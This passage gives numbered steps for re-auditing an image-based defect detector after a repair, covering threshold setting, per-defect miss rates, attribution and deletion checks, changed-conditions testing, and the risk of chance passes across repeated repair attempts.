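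3. **Set a new threshold.** Use separate normal photographs, since a blur or an edit changes the whole scale of the scores. Then report the AUC and the false negative rate for each type of defect. If the detector catches all 30 hairline scratches in the test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.
4. **Repeat the explanation checks on both detectors.** Use the same attribution method, settings, reference inputs and fillings for the old and new versions. Trace the score through any added layer to the original photograph. With an 11 by 11 blur, the regions replaced in the deletion test should be considerably wider than 11 pixels, or the surroundings will leak into them. Replacing the old, irrelevant feature should now barely change the score, while replacing the defect should lower it.
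5. **Run the changed-conditions test once.** Photograph the same fresh parts under the old and new conditions, so that a difference in score can't come from a difference between parts. Explain the new misses and false alarms as well as the correct alarms.
6. **Apply the criteria as written.** If the detector fails, use these parts to diagnose the new fault and collect others for the next audit. Suppose an engineer tries ten useless repairs, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 40%.
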